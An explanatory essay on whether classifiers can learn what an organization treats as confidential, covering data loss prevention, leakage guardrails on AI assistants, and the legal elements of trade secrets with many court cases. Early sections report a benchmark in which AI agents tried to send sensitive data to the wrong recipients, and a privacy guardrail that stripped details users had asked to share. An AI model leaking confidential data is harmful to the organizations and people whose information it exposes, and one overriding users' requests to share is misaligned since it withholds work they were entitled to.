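# Can a classifier learn what an organization considers confidential?

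## What does it mean for a classifier to learn what is confidential?

Confidential information is information that an organization wants to keep within a limited audience, whether or not the law calls it a trade secret. It often leaks through ordinary mistakes, such as when an employee attaches the wrong spreadsheet, forwards a thread with an old quotation at the bottom, or pastes a contract into a chatbot. Companies now also give AI agents access to their mail and files, and agents make similar mistakes. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 current language models as agents inside simulated companies, with working imitations of products such as Salesforce and Slack. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (about 11%), the agent tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience, for example patient identifiers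 or a confidential score for the risk that a customer would not renew. The requests were ordinary, but every task contained some kind of trap, so this share does not estimate how often agents leak data in everyday work.

The usual defence is data loss prevention (DLP), software that inspects stored, moving or in-use data and logs, warns about or blocks suspected leaks. It needs some way to identify confidential data, and many organizations would like to use a classifier for this. A classifier is a program that assigns an item to a category, here confidential or not. It usually learns from examples, so nobody has to write down what makes a document confidential. A person or a rule labels each document in a collection as confidential or not, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

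A classifier has learned what an organization considers confidential if it correctly labels both its training examples and new items. It may match the training labels by relying on features that have little to do with secrecy, such as the legal department's letterhead, and then miss a secret that somebody types into a chat.

### Finding, deciding, acting

A data loss prevention (DLP) system finds data, decides whether it is confidential, and acts on that decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which handles benefits and state pensions, specifies in its *Security Standard* (2026) what DLP software must do there.

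To find confidential data, a system needs access to files on a server or cloud service, messages passing through an email or internet gateway, and data on laptops, where a person might copy it to a USB stick, print it or take a screenshot. A scanner at the gateway cannot read an encrypted message, so DWP wants the check to run before encryption.

DWP lists several methods for making the decision. Software can look for patterns such as National Insurance numbers, the UK's personal identifiers for tax and benefits. It can fingerprint protected documents by storing hashes (short codes computed from a text) of their passages and looking for the same hashes in outgoing text. It can read a document's existing classification label. It can also check where a message is going, because material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or higher must not go to addresses outside government, with possible exceptions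 for encrypted transmissions.

The action can be a log entry, a warning, quarantine or a block. DWP requires new controls to start in log-only mode, so that staff can see which ordinary business the controls would have interrupted. A control moves on to warnings, and later to blocking, only when the data owner approves.

A leakage guardrail checks what a person or an AI system is about to send and is meant to stop confidential information from reaching the wrong recipient. On an AI assistant, it does the same job as DLP. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for company use of language models, checks the user's prompt before it enters the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user. Checking prompts matters because a prompt to an outside provider leaves the company as soon as the user sends it. An assistant that can send email also needs a check on its outgoing messages. In *Trust and Task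 Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) describe one in a personal assistant made by their own company, Wajo AI. The guardrail holds an email while the assistant asks the user about it, or removes a private detail and allows the rest to be sent.

Commercial guardrails can be quite simple. Microsoft documents two checks for its workplace assistant, Copilot. An administrator can select types of data, such as card numbers, passport numbers or a type the company has defined, and Copilot then doesn't answer typed prompts that contain them. This check doesn't cover files uploaded with a prompt. An administrator can also select sensitivity labels, such as Highly Confidential, and Copilot then leaves the contents of files and emails with those labels out of its answers. This second check depends on a person or rule having already labelled the material.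 Neither check determines whether the company would mind an unlabelled strategy memo getting out.

### Three kinds of confidential matter

Part of the trouble is that the word "confidential" covers things with little in common.

Regulated data is the easiest to describe. A law or an industry rule names the categories in advance, such as payment card numbers, passport numbers, and health records. Much of this data has a fixed form that is the same at every company, so a vendor can ship detection rules with the product. Health records only partly fit this pattern, because a patient number has a fixed form but a doctor's note can contain anything.

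Trade secrets have no common form. The law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has value for that reason, and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A recipe, a machine's settings and source code can all qualify. A detector trained on one company's recipes would be of little use to a company whose secret is software.

Only contract or custom protects some internal matters, such as drafts, pay, negotiating positions or a plan to close an office. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) tests AI agents in 125 invented work situations and sorts the sensitive material in them into nine types. These include unreleased drafts, personnel records, pricing and margin analyses, board minutes, and gossip between colleagues, even when it involves no business secret. Patents and trade secrets share a type, which is a little odd, since anyone may read a published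 patent. In one of the paper's examples of failure, an agent reveals a walk-away price, the limit beyond which a party to a negotiation would rather have no deal. A walk-away price looks like any other price in a document, but revealing it does damage because the other side did not know it.

These kinds overlap. A customer list may be a trade secret, contain regulated personal data and fall under a non-disclosure agreement, all at once.

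### Text and context

Suppose a sales email contains the sentence "We can offer Marlow Dairy the 20-litre drum at $84 a unit." The sentence is harmless when sent to Marlow Dairy, the customer receiving the offer, but it is a leak when sent to a rival supplier, who then knows what price to beat. Once the company publishes a price list with the same figure, the price is no longer secret.

The words are the same in all three cases, so a classifier that receives only the text must give the same answer each time, and at least one will be wrong. The customer does not get the offer if the answer is "confidential", and the rival gets the price if it is "not confidential". A larger model or more training data would not help, because the input lacks the facts that distinguish the cases.

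How much this matters in practice depends on the traffic. If nearly every message that quotes Marlow's price goes to Marlow, a text-only classifier could let all of them through and seldom be wrong, but the few messages it got wrong would be the leaks.

A classifier may instead receive the context along with the text: the sender, the recipient, the date, any agreement between the parties, the purpose, and what is already public. Even a classifier that receives only the text may get some context, such as a customer's name at the start of an email or an embargo date printed at the top of a page.

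Definitions of DLP have long covered both content and context. A 2015 glossary from the US Committee on National Security Systems includes content inspection and analysis of a transaction's context, such as its originator, medium, timing and recipient. *A Learning oriented DLP System based on Classification Model* (Gupta and Kush, 2020) makes the same distinction and counts size, time, format, sender and receiver as context, but the classifier it describes uses the frequencies of words in each document. One core principle in DWP's requirements is that controls must focus on the content of data "regardless of location, application, or user", yet other clauses call for checks on the recipient's domain and stricter treatment of staff who are about to leave.

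A program usually needs context to recognize a leak. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what rewarding misbehaviour in training does to language models, uses a model to judge whether an AI assistant's response leaked anything. The judge has to check whether the response passes on actual documents, specifications or sensitive data, whether the recipient's address is outside the company, whether the recipient is a government agency with a legal right to the material, and whether the content is non-public. The response alone may be enough to tell whether it contains a specification, but it is rarely enough to tell whether that specification is already public.

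Whether a document is sensitive is therefore a separate question from whether a message is a leak. A label on Marlow's quotation can record that the sales team wants to limit its audience, but it can't record that somebody will mistype an address tomorrow and send it to the wrong company. A guardrail has to identify leaks, and training a classifier on document labels only teaches it which documents are sensitive.

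### Counting the errors

A false positive is an alarm on something that was not a leak, such as when the offer to Marlow Dairy is quarantined while the customer waits. A false negative is a leak that raised no alarm, so the price reaches the rival and nobody at the company knows.

Reducing false negatives can increase false positives. In tests that tempted the Wajo assistant to repeat private details to other people, Olieslagers and colleagues found no violation in 91% of runs with the guardrails on, compared with 79% with them off. But the privacy guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or a property address, in most of the messages it changed. These removals didn't change any graded outcome, but they sometimes left the recipient without information it needed.

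Precision is the share of alarms that are leaks, recall is the share of leaks that the software catches, and the base rate is the share of all inspected items that are leaks. Suppose the software inspects the 10,000 messages a company sends in a day, and ten of them are leaks, a base rate of 0.1%. If it raises 50 alarms and eight are correct, its precision is 16% and its recall is 80%. Staff have 42 false positives to clear, and two leaks go unnoticed.

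Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure here. The software in this example is right about 99.6% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Three answers

The most hopeful view is that the text carries enough signal for software to recognize confidential information. Confidential documents tend to concern certain projects, come from certain departments and use certain words, and a program with enough examples can learn these patterns. Gupta and Kush report 93% precision for a program that sorts documents into restricted, internal and unrestricted. *SafeGPT* relies partly on the same idea. One of its stages compares the meaning of a prompt with knowledge drawn from the company's internal documents, to catch references that a keyword search would miss. Neither method by itself can tell whether a sentence is going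 to Marlow Dairy or to its supplier's rival.

A second view is that context determines whether information is confidential. It draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Olieslagers and colleagues give the example of a home address, which belongs in a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner. If this view is right, a classifier might still learn what is confidential, but it would need far more input than a document, and somebody would have to supply the relevant facts in a form that a program can use. Even a model that can look up the recipient and the records may judge badly, as the agents that Sadon and colleagues tested often did.

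The remaining proposal is to replace judgement about confidentiality with permissions. An access control list records which people and groups may open a document. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that an AI system should output only material that every intended recipient may already open. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the assistant must check Bob's permissions as well as hers. They object that DLP filters cannot detect whether an answer to Bob derives from data he has no right to see. A permission check gives the same result every time and does not depend on interpreting the text.

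A rule based on permissions works only if the permissions are right. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, notes that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but that many can view far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Permissions can also be too narrow. Marlow Dairy, a customer, is unlikely to be on the access list for its supplier's sales folder, so a strict rule would keep an assistant from using that folder to quote Marlow its own price.

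## Which facts make information a trade secret, and are any of them in the text?

Trade secrets have the most exact definition of any information that organizations call confidential, and judges have to give reasons when they decide whether information meets it. That makes trade secrets a good test of how much a program could learn from a document alone. Although a leakage guardrail does not have to settle legal rights, trade secret cases depend on facts that also affect how much harm a leak does, such as who already knows the information and who would profit from learning it.

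### Three statutes

Federal law defines a trade secret in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 put into its present form. The definition covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, however the owner stores it. Such information is a trade secret if the owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and it has "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it "through proper means". Reverse engineering (working backwards from a product to learn how somebody made it) and independent development are proper means. Theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy are improper.

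State law is similar. Almost every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that a national conference of state commissioners approved in 1979 and amended in 1985. The text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, requires efforts "reasonable under the circumstances" to maintain secrecy, and otherwise nearly matches the federal wording. The accompanying official comment explains the terms through examples.

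Article 2 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, also of 2016, sets three requirements. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible "within the circles that normally deal with" that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. This wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, according to WIPO's overview of EU law.

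The American list of subjects covers almost anything a business might write down, so the subject alone can't separate trade secrets from other information. The other conditions depend on what people know, what they could find out, what they would gain from the information, and what the owner did to keep it from them. Sometimes there is no text to inspect, because facts an employee has only memorized may be trade secrets if they meet the definition, under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States.

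### Not generally known

Information can lose its secrecy even if the general public never learns it. The comment to the Uniform Act gives the example of a metal-casting method that is unknown to most people but familiar in the foundry industry. If the main people who could profit from the method know it, it is not a trade secret. Congress brought the federal definition closer to this rule in 2016 by replacing "the public" with a reference to people who could obtain value from the information.

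To find out what an industry knows, a court may hear testimony from its engineers and look at patents, manuals, conference papers and competitors' products. An internal document seldom contains this evidence. An engineer who writes down a casting method has no reason to add how many other foundries use it, and may not know. Finding the same method in a second company's files would not rule out a trade secret, because the Uniform Trade Secrets Act lets several independent developers hold rights in the same secret.

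Information can also stop being a trade secret while the text stays the same. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* concerned the Content Scramble System, the encryption that film studios used on DVDs. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which could undo the encryption, appeared on the internet, and Andrew Bunner was among the many people who posted it. The association that licensed the system sued in December and won a preliminary injunction in January 2000. A California appeals court reversed the injunction in 2004 because copies had spread so widely by January 2000 that the association had not shown there was still a secret to protect.

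The appeals court reasoned that an obscure or short-lived online posting does not necessarily end secrecy if the information never becomes generally known to competitors and others who could use it. So even a program that could search the web and find a matching page would still need to establish other facts, such as how long the page had been up and whether anyone in the trade had seen it.

### Not readily ascertainable

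Information may be unknown in an industry and still be easy to find. Under the comment to the Uniform Act, information is readily ascertainable if it is available in trade journals, reference books or other published materials, and the design of many products can be learned as soon as they go on sale. But if reverse engineering is slow and expensive, the design can remain a trade secret, and a competitor who completes it can have a trade secret in the result.

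The evidence here is about how much effort a competitor would need to work out the information. An expert might testify that a competent chemist could identify an ingredient in an afternoon, or that copying a machine would take two years and several purchased samples. A drawing of the machine contains the dimensions a competitor would have to recover, but it doesn't show how hard they are to measure on a finished machine or whether the company has sold one yet.

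Graves (2025), in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, argues that in trade secret cases about technology and the life sciences, courts often ignore the requirement that the information not be readily ascertainable. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a jury awarded Comet $40 million after the trial judge told jurors that XP Power had to prove the alleged secrets were readily ascertainable. The Ninth Circuit held that under the federal statute, Comet had to prove they were not. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) reports that the court ordered a new trial, and notes that California's statute does put this burden on the defendant. Where the evidence is thin, a claim over the same documents could therefore succeed under California's statute and fail under the federal one.

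If a language model can reconstruct a process from scattered publications, a court might call the process readily ascertainable. A label that was correct when an engineer filed a document could then become wrong because somebody else released a better model. No reported decision had directly addressed such reconstruction by April 2026, when IPWatchdog published *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*, which predicts that courts will treat it like any other use of public sources. Lawyers interviewed in March for Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* expected courts to take up the question soon.

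### Secrets made from public parts

A trade secret can be a combination of publicly known parts. The Uniform Act protects a "compilation", and the EU directive requires that the information not be generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A manufacturer might buy a standard pump, filter and resin, and its trade secret could be the order and settings that make them work together. A program that checked each sentence of the process manual against public sources could find every component in a catalogue and fail to recognize that the combination is secret.

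*Compulife Software v. Newman* shows how much the quantity of information taken can matter. Compulife maintained a database of life insurance premiums, and anybody could get a free quote on its website. A hacker working for competitors used a bot to request quotes for nearly every combination of personal details in two ZIP codes, and collected more than 43 million in four days. The judge at the first trial reasoned that taking quotes open to the public could not be misappropriation. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reasoning in 2020. It said that even though the public could get single quotes, the competitors could have misappropriated the database as a whole by taking so large a part of it by such means. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that they had.

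Checking each of the website's 43 million answers separately would have turned up only harmless public quotes. Detecting the taking would have required a count of the quotes that went to the same party and a rough idea of how many a human customer could want. The same problem arises when an AI agent answers a long series of small questions about a customer database and nobody keeps track of the total.

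### Value that comes from secrecy

The owner must also show that the information is worth something because others lack it. Courts look at what the owner spent on developing it, what licensees have paid for it, and how much time or money a competitor would save by having it. Potential value is enough. Before the Uniform Act, an influential summary of the common law required a business to use a trade secret continuously, but the Act also protects an owner who has not yet had a chance to use it.

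Knowledge of what does not work can also qualify. The comment gives the example of long and expensive research which proves that a certain process will fail. A competitor with the report could avoid repeating that research. A classifier is likely to misjudge this sort of document, because a memo that reads "we tried eleven catalysts, none survived above 200 degrees, project closed" looks like the record of an abandoned idea, and its folder may have gone to an archive where nobody reviews the labels any more.

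A document may well mention a research budget or a licence fee. It is less likely to compare the present situation with one in which competitors know the same thing, and the legal test depends on that comparison. For example, knowing about the supplier's $84 offer to Marlow Dairy would help a rival that is bidding this week, but the figure might be worth nothing once Marlow has signed the contract, or once resin prices have moved and everyone has requoted.

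A familiar subject does not prove that information is valuable, either. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a Seventh Circuit decision on customer lists, pricing information and internal business data, which companies tend to list in their confidentiality policies. The court affirmed the dismissal of the claims because the plaintiff had not adequately shown that the information met the definition of a trade secret.

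### Reasonable measures

The requirement of reasonable measures seems the easiest to see in a document, since many companies stamp their papers "Confidential". The comment to the Uniform Act lists other measures: telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to those who need to know, and controlling entry to the plant. It adds that courts do not demand extreme and unduly expensive precautions. It cites a case in which a photographer flew over a DuPont chemical plant during construction, where the court didn't expect DuPont to put a temporary roof over the site.

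How much a company must do to protect a trade secret depends on what the protection would cost. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, a printing press manufacturer, had kept drawings of its replacement parts in a vault and restricted access to them. But it also gave drawings to the outside machine shops that made the parts, and let the shops keep them for later orders. The trial judge thought this so careless that Rockwell had no trade secrets left. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed. Judge Richard Posner wrote that tighter control of the shops would have slowed production and cost money, and that in all but extreme cases a jury should decide whether the extra security was worth the cost.

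The Fourth Circuit took the same approach in a 2025 ruling summarized in Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*. It held that a software company had alleged enough by stating that its employees signed confidentiality agreements, because protective measures must be judged against the nature of the secret and its context. The court was ruling only on the complaint, before anyone had tested the evidence.

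An article in the National Law Review explains that a court assesses a company's secrecy measures as they stood when the alleged misappropriation happened, so a policy adopted afterwards does not help. The same drawing could be a trade secret at a company that locks its cabinets but not at one that leaves them unlocked.

Sometimes trade secret protection depends on whether a company sent a follow-up letter, which the text of the information itself may not show. In *Convolve v. Compaq*, Convolve had explained its methods for making computer disk drives faster and quieter to Compaq and the drive maker Seagate under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement required Convolve to follow up any oral or visual disclosure in writing within twenty days and designate the information as confidential. Convolve didn't do this for several disclosures, and the Federal Circuit held in 2013 that the information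 in them had lost trade secret protection. Convolve argued that everyone involved had understood the discussions to be confidential, but the court held Convolve to the agreement's terms.

A program that read Convolve's presentation could have detected unpublished engineering work in it. To reach the court's answer, it would also have needed the agreement, the date of the meeting, and a search of the correspondence to establish that a letter did not exist, which is hard to learn from examples of text.

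### Disclosure to somebody with no duty of secrecy

An owner can share a trade secret with employees, suppliers and licensees who have agreed to protect it, but sharing it with anyone without that duty can end its legal protection. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over health, safety and environmental data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. Monsanto argued that the agency would be taking its property if it disclosed the data or used them to assess other companies' applications.

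The protection of Monsanto's data depended on when the company had submitted them. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute let applicants designate material as trade secrets and promised them confidentiality. The Court held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise for data it submitted in those years. It could not expect the same for earlier data, because the statute had made no such promise then, or for later data beyond the narrower protection Congress had set by that time. Two toxicology reports with identical wording could therefore have had different protection if Monsanto submitted one before an amendment and the other after it.

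The rule also applies to everyday business. When the supplier sends Marlow Dairy its price without any confidentiality terms, Marlow may be free to show the offer to anyone. The price would still be confidential information, but it may have stopped being a trade secret when the supplier used it for its intended purpose.

Courts have begun to apply the same reasoning to chatbots. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, Rebecca Trinidad claimed that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. A judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in January 2026. Trinidad had not alleged any measures to keep her ideas secret, and by using ChatGPT she had shared them with a company that, under the *Monsanto* rule, had no obligation to protect them. She replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but the judge answered that the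 statute requires information to be secret, and owning it is not enough. She also argued that the terms were coercive. The judge rejected this too, because by accepting the terms she had agreed to the disclosure, whether or not they were enforceable.

A second ruling came in a criminal case, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, did not cover about 31 documents recording the defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about his own defence. One reason was that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because the privacy policy then in force let Anthropic collect what users typed, train on it, and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff added that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude,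 it might arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent covered by the privilege.

IPWatchdog's article concludes that giving confidential information to a public AI platform without safeguards is legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world. The two rulings don't support a conclusion that broad. Trinidad represented herself and lost on a thin complaint, and *Heppner* was not about trade secrets. The conclusion is also in some tension with *Bunner*, where the court cared whether the information had reached people who could exploit it. A formula that sits in a provider's logs has not reached anyone in the foundry industry. Under the *Monsanto* rule that may not matter, since the owner gave the formula to someone who had no duty to keep it secret, but no higher court has yet worked through the question for chatbots.

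The provider's terms will probably decide many of these cases. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) advises that the same information may stay protected in a closed system with contractual controls but lose that protection in an unrestricted public tool. Business contracts can forbid training on a customer's data, restrict review by the provider's staff, and require deletion. IPWatchdog compares such a contract to a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted, but says it is unsettled whether the contract alone would count as a reasonable measure. A court would probably also ask who had access to the tool, what the company's policy allowed, and whether anyone had trained its staff.

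Neither ruling dealt with an employee who pastes the company's secret into a personal account without permission. The company has a better argument in that case, because it did not choose the disclosure and the Uniform Act does not treat every accident as a failure of reasonable efforts. *員工擅自將營業秘密輸入 ChatGPT 法院判恐失保密保護* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese journalist's article that draws on a report in JD Supra, describes a Connecticut lawsuit in which an employee used the transcription service Otter.ai in confidential internal meetings without authorization, and the company had to ask for a preliminary injunction to get the information back. The article also reports that courts disagree about whether entering privileged material into an AI tool gives up the privilege, with some judges treating the tool as an outsider and others as something closer to a word processor.

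A guardrail that checks prompts has to identify the account the employee is using and the contract that covers it, not just the chatbot. Neither the account nor the contract appears in the prompt.

### The case for the text

Reading documents is still useful. Courts routinely infer facts from documents, and a classifier can do the same with the evidence they contain.

Subject matter is the most obvious clue. Source code, process settings and unreleased designs are more likely to be trade secrets than canteen menus are. The level of detail is a better clue. "We heat-treat the blades" could appear in a brochure, but a competitor would probably have to spend money to work out a table of temperatures, holding times and cooling rates. A language model trained on a lot of published engineering may also recognize a textbook procedure as generally known, which could spare a company many false positives.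 A method's absence from the training data is weaker evidence that it is secret, because it may be common knowledge in a trade that publishes little.

A document may also record some of its own history, such as three years of failed trials, a licence fee, or the confidentiality agreement under which the company sent it to a supplier. A marking such as "Confidential: do not copy" is evidence that somebody tried to control the document. In *Rockwell*, Posner noted that precautions can also be evidence of value, since an owner is unlikely to spend money protecting something worthless. But a stamp costs almost nothing, so it is weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the company puts the same footer on every page. The marking may also be lost when an employee copies a paragraph into an email.

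The best argument for a text classifier is that the facts outside the text may be nearly constant within a single company. A court has to compare companies that guard their drawings with companies that don't, but one company may keep all its engineering drawings in the same locked system, under the same employment contracts, with the same few competitors wanting them. A document's subject can then predict its status quite well, even though the subject is not what makes it secret. A classifier could learn from examples that drawings of the new press are secret at that company, and be right about almost all of them.

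The classifier would keep giving that answer after the facts changed. US patent applications generally become public 18 months after filing. Publication ends the invention's secrecy but doesn't change the text of the draft application in the company's files. The same happens when a product goes on sale and competitors can take it apart, or when the company sends a drawing to a customer who has not signed a confidentiality agreement. The classifier would need to receive these events as inputs, or somebody would have to relabel the documents and retrain it.

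Some of the missing facts are in other systems. The metadata a computer stores about a file, such as its owner, dates and permissions, can show part of what a company did to restrict access. Contracts, publication records and sales data can supply other facts. The table matches the elements of the definition with these sources. Disclosure has its own row because so many of the cases depended on it.

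| Element | What the text can show | What metadata can show | What only outside records can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not generally known | Whether the content resembles published material; any mention of a publication or embargo | When somebody created the file; whether it sits on a public site | What people in the industry know at the relevant date; how far any online copy has spread |
| Not readily ascertainable | How exact and detailed the content is; which parts it combines | Very little, beyond the dates of versions | Patents, journals and products on sale; expert evidence on the time and cost of reverse engineering |
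| Independent economic value from secrecy | Subject matter; stated costs, licence fees or failed trials | How long people worked on the file and who still opens it | What competitors lack and would gain; whether the information is still current |
| Reasonable measures | Confidentiality markings; references to an agreement | Permissions, encryption and access logs | Signed agreements, staff training, locks on the plant; what better protection would have cost |
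| No disclosure to people without a duty of secrecy | Named recipients; sometimes the terms of a disclosure | Sharing history and recipients' addresses | Contracts with those recipients, required follow-up letters, and the terms of any AI tool that received the content |

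## What do misappropriation lawsuits show about stating a secret precisely?

A company can call a whole folder confidential for years without deciding which facts in it are secret. It has to decide if it sues for misappropriation, which means claiming that somebody acquired, used or disclosed its trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. People who label documents to train a classifier face the same decision, usually with less time and without a lawyer's help. Lawsuits therefore show how precisely organizations can describe their secrets when a lot of money depends on it.

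### Reasonable particularity

US courts expect a plaintiff to identify its trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what people in the trade already know. A defendant needs to know which method the plaintiff means before it can show that the method appears in a textbook. A judge or jury with no technical training also can't fill in what the plaintiff leaves vague.

Section 2019.210 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires the plaintiff to identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before discovery about it begins. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. According to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Gives Guidance on Specification of Trade Secrets* (2021), the rule is meant to limit what the plaintiff may ask for. Otherwise a plaintiff could search a competitor's files and then claim whatever it found there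 as its own secret. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Pleading Standard for DTSA Claims* quotes a trial judge who also wanted to keep a plaintiff from "indulging in shifting sands", meaning redefining its secret as the case went on.

Plaintiffs have a sound commercial reason to stay vague. The defendant is often a competitor, which can learn from an exact description where the valuable information is and where to direct its own research.

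The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has no equivalent rule about timing, and two appeals court decisions show the effect. In the Ninth Circuit's *InteliClear, LLC v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), InteliClear had licensed a securities database to ETC, which later built its own. A forensic expert hired by InteliClear thought ETC's programmer had repeatedly consulted InteliClear's system while building the new one. InteliClear first described its secrets as the system's "unique design and concepts", along with its formulas, processes, tables, fields and logic. When ETC asked the judge to rule without a trial, the architect of InteliClear's system filed a sealed statement that named particular tables, columns, account identifiers and methods of filling the tables with data.

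The trial judge ruled for ETC. He objected that the architect had identified only "some" of the secrets, so InteliClear could add others later. ETC had complained that it couldn't tell whether InteliClear claimed every column in the tables or only the columns the architect had named. The appeals court reversed, because InteliClear needed to identify only one secret well enough for a jury to consider, and ETC had asked for the ruling just a day after discovery started. The court thought a little discovery would have settled which columns InteliClear claimed.

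The Ninth Circuit's *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025) went further. Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, accused a former business partner of taking nine trade secrets, with names such as "customer database" and "marketing plan". The trial judge applied California's rule, although Quintara had sued only under the federal statute. He ordered Quintara to explain why each secret was valuable and how the company had protected it, and to list the elements of each secret as a patent lists its claims. Quintara expanded its descriptions to a paragraph or more each and split two of the secrets into four, for a total of eleven. The judge struck out nine as too vague. Quintara dropped one of the remaining two, and a jury found for Ruifeng on the other.

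The appeals court held that the judge should not have struck out the nine claimed secrets. Whether a description is particular enough is a question of fact under the federal statute, so a court should usually answer it at trial or on a motion for judgment after discovery. White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California* predicts that the ruling will make federal cases easier to bring and maintain in California. But the court did not decide that Quintara's descriptions were particular enough. It gave the company more time to make them precise, and it said that a judge may still limit early discovery to identifying the secrets.

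### Descriptions that courts reject

In *InteliClear*, the Ninth Circuit collected examples of descriptions that had failed. In *IDX v. Epic*, a software company gave the court the complete documentation for its product, which ran to 43 pages. The Seventh Circuit called this both too vague and too inclusive. The pages mixed any secrets with material that goes into every software package, and the company left the court to find the secrets. The pages also covered the look of the data entry screens, which anyone using the program could see.

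In *X6D v. Li-Tek*, a California federal court refused to let a plaintiff identify its secrets by pointing to hundreds of documents that supposedly reflected them. In another case, Imax claimed the "dimensions and tolerances" of its equipment but had not stated the numbers after four rounds of supplementary answers. It lost because by then only the exact figures would have been specific enough. By contrast, a federal court accepted a description of the particular arrangement of tables, fields and joins (links between tables) in a billing company's database.

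Companies commonly label documents in the ways these courts rejected. Labeling a whole folder "confidential" resembles X6D's hundreds of documents, and labeling a whole manual resembles IDX's 43 pages. If a company trains a classifier on such labels, most of the text in its confidential examples will be ordinary. The classifier may learn to recognize the manual's layout and vocabulary, which could be enough to stop somebody from emailing the entire file. But it could easily miss a single table of tolerances pasted into a message, and it could block a harmless page of installation instructions.

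More precise labels create a security problem. InteliClear and Quintara both filed their detailed descriptions under seal, because a list of exactly what is secret is easier for a competitor to use than the documents it came from. A company that wrote such a list for a classifier would have to guard it at least as carefully as the documents.

### Companies that mark everything

Some companies avoid stating their secrets precisely by declaring all their information confidential. This can help them show that they took reasonable measures to protect a secret, which is one part of the legal definition. In *InteliClear*, the Ninth Circuit accepted confidentiality terms in licences as such measures. But those terms didn't identify which parts of the database were secret, and marking every page confidential wouldn't do so either.

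Courts may refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that covers too much. In *TLS Management v. Rodríguez-Toledo* (2020), a tax-planning firm in Puerto Rico sued a man who had worked for it. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit held his confidentiality agreement unenforceable because it covered publicly available information and general knowledge he gained at the firm. The firm's trade secret claim also failed, because the firm had not adequately separated its alleged secrets from public knowledge. A California appeals court reached a similar result that year in *Brown v. TGS Management*, because the employer had defined confidential information so broadly that the agreement effectively barred a former employee from working in his field.

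Marking every document "confidential" is even less useful for training. The classifier has no examples of documents the company is willing to share, and it can match every label by always answering "confidential".

### Skill and memory

Every employee who changes jobs takes some valuable information along. A chemist who has spent ten years on adhesives knows which approaches tend to work, and courts let her old employer protect a particular formula but not prevent her from using that experience elsewhere. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of US law, suggests several ways to distinguish the two. A court can ask whether the knowledge is specific to the employer or common in the industry, how much the employer and the employee each contributed to it, and whether protecting it would keep the employee from finding work suited to her qualifications.

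Memorizing a secret does not turn it into general skill. In the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008), Robert Martin worked for a firm that ran retirement plans for about 500 clients. He set up a competing company while still employed there, resigned without taking any documents, and won 15 of the clients using information he remembered. The firm had never asked him to sign an employment contract or a noncompete agreement. Martin argued that his former employer should not control the use of his memory. The court upheld an award of $25,973 against him because Ohio's trade secret statute protects information in any form, including memory. The court noted that most states agree, but that courts in Georgia and Louisiana had protected only tangible customer lists.

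The court added that every employee has memories "casually retained" from ordinary work, and that the statute doesn't cover those unless they are trade secrets. It did not explain how many remembered clients amount to a client list. York University's *Is Knowledge Now Infringing On Trade Secret?* criticizes the decision for leaving unclear which memories are protected, and predicts more lawsuits as a result.

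In Martin's case, fingerprinting would have had no copied passage to match. If he had emailed the 15 names to his new company, a program that didn't know the firm's clients could not have distinguished them from any other list of businesses.

### The AI industry's lawsuits

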